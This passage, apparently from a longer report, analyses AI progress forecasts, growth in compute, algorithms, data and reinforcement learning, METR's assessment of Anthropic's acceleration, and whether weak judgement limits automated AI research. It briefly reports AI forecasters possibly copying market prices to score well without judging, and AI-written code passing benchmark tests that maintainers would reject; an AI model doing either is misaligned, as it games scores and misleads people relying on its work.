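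Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the markets. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices FRI showed it. A system that repeats a good market price will score well without judging anything, just as a judge model can match experts' ratings by learning their habits. Nobody has published a test of whether the newest systems copy market prices. The *Financial Times* tested an AI forecaster on US interest-rate decisions and found that it did about as well as the market, partly because it consulted market trackers.

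Good Judgment contrasts this with its own forecasters, who put the chance of a rate cut in September 2025 at 100% while the market was in the low 90s. The cut happened, but a market price of 92% gets a Brier score of 0.006 for that decision, so the forecasters' advantage was tiny. It would take many such decisions to show that they reliably beat the market.

Results elsewhere are less favourable to AI. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, AI systems have nearly caught up with ordinary users but still trail professional forecasters. FRI planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would at least replace the old baseline. For now, the extrapolation looks roughly right about ForecastBench scores but unproven for forecasting in general.

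Predicting events is closer to quality judgement than coding is, because it requires weighing incomplete evidence. But every question on ForecastBench eventually gets an answer, so developers can automatically score thousands of old forecasts and see which methods work. Nobody can do that for judgements about which of two research proposals is better.

### Why the record is weak evidence about judgement

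None of the predictions in the first table is about telling better work from worse. Forecasters have, understandably, made very few predictions of that kind. In March 2026, Cotra put the chance of AI fully automating AI research by the end of the year at about 10%. Cotra noted in Planned Obsolescence that this would take research judgement and creativity, at which AI still seemed worse than people. Cotra had a trend line for software tasks but none for judgement.

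Checking a forecast also requires a score, so past forecasts mostly cover tasks that are easy to score. Developers find these tasks easier to train on too, and Epoch AI points out that Anthropic often puts SWE-bench Verified first when it announces a model. Scores on the benchmarks that forecasters use are therefore likely to improve.

Two results suggest that progress can be slower on benchmarks that developers care about less, though two cases are too few to establish a rule. In Steinhardt's 2021 forecasting exercise, progress on the robustness test fell short of the forecast. WeirdML showed no acceleration when three other measures did, and Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at tasks set up like WeirdML's.

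Choosing examples afterwards distorts the record further. Suppose forecasters predict a gain of 20 points on each of 20 benchmarks, and scores then rise by 40 points on ten of them and stay the same on the other ten. The forecasts were right on average, but a reviewer who looks only at the benchmarks that AI has solved will find ten forecasts that were each 20 points too low, and may conclude that people always underestimate AI. The other ten are easy to forget because few people write about scores that haven't changed.

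Steinhardt and the AI Digest avoided this problem by fixing their questions in advance, but citing only the MATH result brings it back. Even the full survey provides less evidence than five independent benchmarks would, because models that do well on one of its benchmarks tend to do well on the others. A year of unusually fast or slow progress would have moved scores on most of the five in the same direction.

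The accuracy of people's benchmark forecasts also doesn't settle their broader disagreements about AI. In the survey, those who expected machines to outdo human workers by 2030 predicted higher scores than those who expected it later, but Epoch AI found no significant difference in the two groups' accuracy. Someone can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still expect AI to take decades to do most work, because they think benchmarks leave out what matters. AI systems passed the level of human experts on RE-Bench in 2025, roughly on schedule, but its problems are well defined and give quick feedback, and solving them did not automate AI research.

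The same goes for quality judgement. One forecaster might believe that judgement improves in step with coding, and another that it lags further behind each year. If both expect the same coding scores, even accurate predictions of those scores can't show which view is right. To test their views, the forecasters would have to predict something they disagree about, such as how often next year's best model will agree with researchers on the TASTE proposals, and record their predictions before anyone runs the test.

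## What could slow or speed the trend

Forecasters who extend a trend line assume that whatever has raised it so far will keep raising it. Ho and colleagues extended their capability trend to October 2028 and got a time horizon of about 17 weeks, but they warned that the calculation doesn't account for what drives the trend.

The main inputs are training compute, data, algorithmic efficiency, reinforcement learning and research labour. Forecasters often combine two of them into effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms:

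effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

If efficiency rises sixfold, developers can reach the same capability with a sixth of the compute. Data and reinforcement learning affect how much capability a developer gets from that compute, and research labour produces better algorithms. A slowdown in one input may not show in the overall trend if another speeds up.

| Input | Recent growth | Main limits |
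|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Roughly 3 to 4 times a year | Chips, electricity and money |
| Text for pretraining | About 1.9 times a year, if it keeps pace with compute | Supply of good text |
| Expert-labelled data | No reliable public figure | Experts' time |
| Algorithmic efficiency | About 6 times a year | Ideas, and compute to test them |
| Reinforcement learning | Fast since 2024, but no reliable public figure | Its share of total compute |
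| Research labour | AI may make Anthropic's researchers about 10 times as fast | Compute for experiments, and judgement |

(The compute figure is a historical estimate. The figure for text follows from the Chinchilla law, under which text should grow with roughly the square root of compute.)

### How a slowdown moves the date

Suppose a judge model needs 1,000 times today's effective compute to reach the expert bar. This number is made up, but the growth rates come from the table. If training compute grows 3.5 times a year and efficiency grows 6 times, effective compute grows 21 times a year, and the wait is

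ln(1,000) ÷ ln(21) = 2.3 years, or 27 months

If the growth rate halves, effective compute takes twice as long to grow by any given factor, so it grows by a factor of √21, or about 4.6, each year.

| What happens | Months to the expert bar |
|---|---|
| Both inputs keep growing | 27 |
| Growth halves after one year | 42 |
| Training compute stops growing | 46 |
| Growth halves now | 54 |
| Efficiency stops improving | 66 |

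If the trend immediately slowed to half its speed, the remaining wait would double, so a six-month forecast would become one year and a five-year forecast would become ten. The forecast in the row where training compute stops growing is probably too optimistic, because researchers also need compute to find better algorithms.

### Algorithms and compute

The sixfold estimate for efficiency comes from Ho and colleagues, who compared how much training compute models from different dates needed to reach the same capability. With compute growing 3.5 times a year, better algorithms would account for about 59% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale.

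The true share of progress due to algorithms may be higher. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Outside estimates put GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations. If training compute had grown 3.5 times a year since then, it would have reached about 10^27 operations by 2026.

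Kaplan adds that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models have typically been too high. If the error is proportionally larger for recent models than for older ones, calculations based on those estimates overstate the contribution of compute and understate that of algorithms. If the estimates are too high by the same factor for every model, the growth rates don't change.

Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Developers use it to test hundreds of ideas before they train the final model, so a shortage of chips could slow algorithmic progress even at a company whose final training runs are fairly small.

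More efficient algorithms should improve models' judgement to the extent that they make models better at predicting and understanding text in general. An improvement that only reduces the compute needed to train on mathematics problems would help much less.

### Chips, power and money

Growth in training compute will eventually reach physical limits. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the argument that the recent growth rate would last until about 2026, when AI companies would each have a data centre campus using one gigawatt of power, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

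If compute keeps growing 3.5-fold a year from that point and chips do 40% more work per unit of electricity each year, a company's need for power will grow 2.5-fold a year, to about 6 gigawatts in 2028 and 39 in 2030. Building that much generation and connecting it to the grid usually takes years, as does building new chip factories, so spending more can't relieve a shortage quickly.

So far, revenue has helped pay for the expansion. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in 2026. The growth rate has risen largely because Anthropic, which has been growing about tenfold a year, makes up an increasing share of the total. Anthropic would have to keep up that pace as a much bigger company for the combined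 rate to last.

Investors became less confident in autumn 2026. 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (December 2026) that an index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November. In *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026), Reuters reported worries about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the US midterm election results would slow data centre construction.

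A fall in share prices slows the trend only if companies then build less, and probably after a delay, because data centres already under construction will still open. Some companies could also still raise money, such as Anthropic, which Newsroom America says had a blockbuster stock market debut in the same period. A forecast for 2027 therefore depends little on the autumn's share prices, but one for 2030 depends on investors continuing to pay for much larger projects.

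A shortage of compute would slow progress on both checkable tasks and judgement, since both benefit from larger models and more experiments. It might slow judgement less in fields where good labels are already scarcer than compute.

### Data and experts' time

Developers can make more training data for checkable tasks by generating new problems and scoring the answers with a program. They can't score judgements of quality this way, so they have to get labels from experts, later outcomes or other models.

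Experts' labels are expensive for an academic group, but a leading AI company can easily afford them. At $100 an hour, the five years of expert time needed to score 61,000 research proposals would cost about $1 million, a small fraction of the cost of a large data centre.

The number of suitable experts is harder to increase. If a narrow field has 200 leading specialists and each gives 20 hours a year, they can make 24,000 ten-minute ratings, enough to rate 8,000 proposals three times each. Paying more might persuade them to give more hours, but training new specialists takes many years. Companies could use less experienced raters, but would risk training the model towards a lower standard.

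Old ratings lose value as models change. Raychev and colleagues used an AI judge of short stories to train another model, and the judge became unreliable once that model wrote stories unlike those the judge had been trained on. A company may therefore need to keep collecting new ratings, including ratings of work that no human would have produced.

This limit would slow AI's progress in judgement far more than its progress on checkable tasks. It would also affect some fields more than others, because AI companies employ many people who can judge AI research but few who can judge medieval history or maritime law.

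### The fading gain from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning accounts for much of the rapid progress since 2024. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. If these are ECI points, the difference is about 17 months of progress at the rate Planned Obsolescence measured at the start of 2026. Epoch AI cautions that, at about the same time, developers used more reinforcement learning, let models write out their reasoning, and gave them more compute while answering.

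Some of this growth was easy because reinforcement learning started small. If it uses 1% of a developer's training compute, increasing it tenfold raises the total by only 9%. That takes less than a month if total compute grows 3.5 times a year. Once reinforcement learning uses half the compute, another tenfold increase requires 5.5 times as much total compute, or about 16 months of growth. The gains then slow to the pace at which developers can get more chips, unless better methods make up the difference.

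*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that reinforcement learning had nearly caught up with pretraining by the time of Grok 4 and possibly GPT-5, both from 2025. If the acceleration then stopped, it would permanently bring the long-term trend forward by less than a year. A forecast that extended the faster slope would become less accurate each year.

The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues measured a doubling time of 3.6 months. The argument could still be right, because improvements in pretraining could have made up for the fading gains from reinforcement learning.

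A slowdown of this kind would probably affect checkable tasks more than judgement, since most of the easily scaled training used tasks that a program can score. Judgement might then lag by less, but only because progress on checkable tasks had slowed.

### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 22 November 2026) presents OpenAI's record of pretraining loss for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same set of OpenAI's own code. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, considers better prediction of data the main source of progress in AI.

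In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures for METR. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Under the scaling law, steady growth in effective compute should make loss fall more and more slowly.

The ratio is large partly because earlier progress was slow. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. METR's two lines imply an average fall of about 0.05 a year since GPT-3.5, and the recent rate is about three times that.

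gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied a two-year backlog of research at once. As evidence, gw cites OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw presents the backlog as the default explanation, not as an established fact. If gw is right, progress should slow again once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

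The measurement also has weaknesses. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens during the period and that the test set is small. He also reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the graph's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out.

Broader measures of capability have not broken from their trends in the same way. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's hypothesis that the gap arises because models differ in how well they use additional output when answering. A model with much better pretraining might gain less from writing out long reasoning, so its final score would rise less than expected from its loss.

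Better pretraining is a more promising route to judgement than more reinforcement learning on mathematics, because the text that models learn to predict includes reviews, legal opinions and editors' comments. But OpenAI measured loss on code, which doesn't show how much better the models became at predicting a referee's verdict. 虎嗅网's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026), a Chinese account of Pachocki's post, reports that once loss fell below 0.8, major advances appeared in mathematics and cybersecurity, two fields with many tasks that a program can check.

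Companies might also slow pretraining deliberately. Pachocki proposes that each company set limits based partly on loss and stay within them until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but points out that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. According to Lorica, Anthropic warns that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning. If so, the limit could slow progress in judgement more than progress on tasks with checkable results, which benefit most directly from reinforcement learning.

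### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence of acceleration comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, staff and AI use.

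METR estimates that progress on well-specified tasks has become roughly twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The public evidence for this is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The result depends on how METR analyses the scores. Other reasonable methods give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Anthropic said it redacted the stronger evidence because it could help competitors.

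METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI's contribution to research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably influenced its start in late 2025. If AI is responsible, the acceleration could reinforce itself, as better models speed up the research that produces the next ones.

Another explanation is that Anthropic was late to benefit from reinforcement learning. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024, still updated), nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's rate of progress on the ECI roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's doubled about a year later. Each company sped up once, so the industry's best models are not improving at four times the original rate. On this view, Anthropic's acceleration would be a one-time increase, with no reason to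 expect another.

The graph could also show a jump followed by a smaller change in pace. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) fits METR's data well with a sudden improvement when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. Since more than one explanation fits, readers can't identify the cause from the public scores. METR's attribution to AI may still be right, but they have to trust its reading of evidence they can't see.

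#### What a doubling would require

Cotra (2026) explains why AI would have to speed up researchers by much more than two times to double overall progress, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. At the growth rates above, effective compute normally grows 21-fold a year, so doubling its rate of growth means growing 441-fold (21²). If training compute still grows 3.5-fold, efficiency has to grow 126-fold instead of 6-fold, which is 2.7 times as fast on a logarithmic scale.

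Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so that

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

Without extra compute, labour has to become about 7.3 (2.7²) times as productive. Cotra gives a range of 4 to 9 times. Ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra thinks sustaining the faster pace might now require labour to be about 10 times as productive. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times.

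These numbers agree, but the calculation magnifies any error in METR's estimate. A 1.3-fold acceleration requires about 2.3 times as much labour, and a threefold acceleration requires about 19 times as much. Staff may also overestimate how much AI helps them.

Experiments can measure AI's effect on research labour more directly. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's final performance after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The experiment compared two models rather than AI with no AI, and anyone can check how fast a script runs by timing it.

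The same limit applies to the Anthropic assessment, because its scores come from well-specified tasks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers the central finding significant but says it is unclear how far it extends to more complex work. Faster research would bring better general models sooner, and some of that gain should carry over to judging quality, but experts would have no more time to label data.

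### Google DeepMind's evidence

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly accelerated its overall progress. According to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more compute and investment.

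A month later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 2026).

These accounts are hard to fully reconcile. AI's contribution may have grown between October and late November, or Kavukcuoglu may have meant that AI helped with many parts of the work without changing the overall rate. The October report deserves more weight because it describes measurements, while the later remark gives no figure.

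Google's result is a reason not to apply Anthropic's acceleration to the whole industry. It doesn't contradict METR's result, since the companies may use AI differently or be at different stages. Forecasters could use the long-run rate as one scenario and twice that rate as another. If effective compute doubled in half the time, the 27-month wait in the earlier example would fall to about 14 months, provided that judgement benefited as much as the tasks METR measured.

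### Weak judgement as a limit on automated research

AI may need better judgement to sustain the accelerating progress that is expected to improve its judgement. A system with poor research judgement chooses less promising experiments and misreads more of the results, so it finds fewer improvements, and the next model arrives later or is less capable than it would have been.

METR's assessment somewhat supports this concern. Bot Mutiny reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers saw "signs of life". According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of various bottlenecks, so the public can't tell whether it covered judgement.

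However, an AI could make up for poor choices by running many small experiments. If 20% of a good researcher's ideas work and only 5% of an AI's do, the AI can find as many good ideas by running four times as many experiments. The agents that Chen and colleagues tested worked this way, with training runs of about half an hour on one chip.

Cotra's formula gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. If AI makes labour ten times as productive but its weaker judgement makes each unit of experiment compute only a quarter as useful, algorithmic progress runs at √(10 × 0.25), or about 1.6, times the old rate. With human-level judgement, it would run at √10, or about 3.2, times the old rate. In this example, weak judgement halves the pace of algorithmic progress, but progress is still faster than without AI.

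Choosing poor ideas to test also produces more false discoveries. Suppose an AI tests 1,000 ideas, of which 50 are good, and the test passes 80% of good ideas and 5% of bad ones. Then 40 good ideas and about 48 bad ones will pass. Repeating the test on those 88 would leave about 32 good ideas and two or three bad ones, and would require 9% more experiments. When tests are cheap and their errors are independent, repeating them can replace much of the judgement about which ideas are good.

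Repeating a test doesn't help when it measures the wrong thing. METR's *Notes* reports that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified. Those changes would have passed again if the tests had been rerun.

It also helps less when experiments are expensive. An improvement that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and a company can afford only a few full-scale training runs, so someone has to decide which ideas to test that way. Coming up with good ideas may also be a constraint. A commenter on a post by Kwa says that AI lets their team test more product ideas at lower cost, but that they find good ones about as often as before.

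Weak judgement in AI models limits some kinds of automated AI research much more than others. Speeding up a training script takes little judgement, because the researcher can time the script to see whether a change worked. Testing whether a new training method makes a model better at judging legal arguments takes much more, because the researcher first has to decide what better judgement would look like and how to measure it. Automated research could speed up the first kind of work for years while people still have to direct the second.
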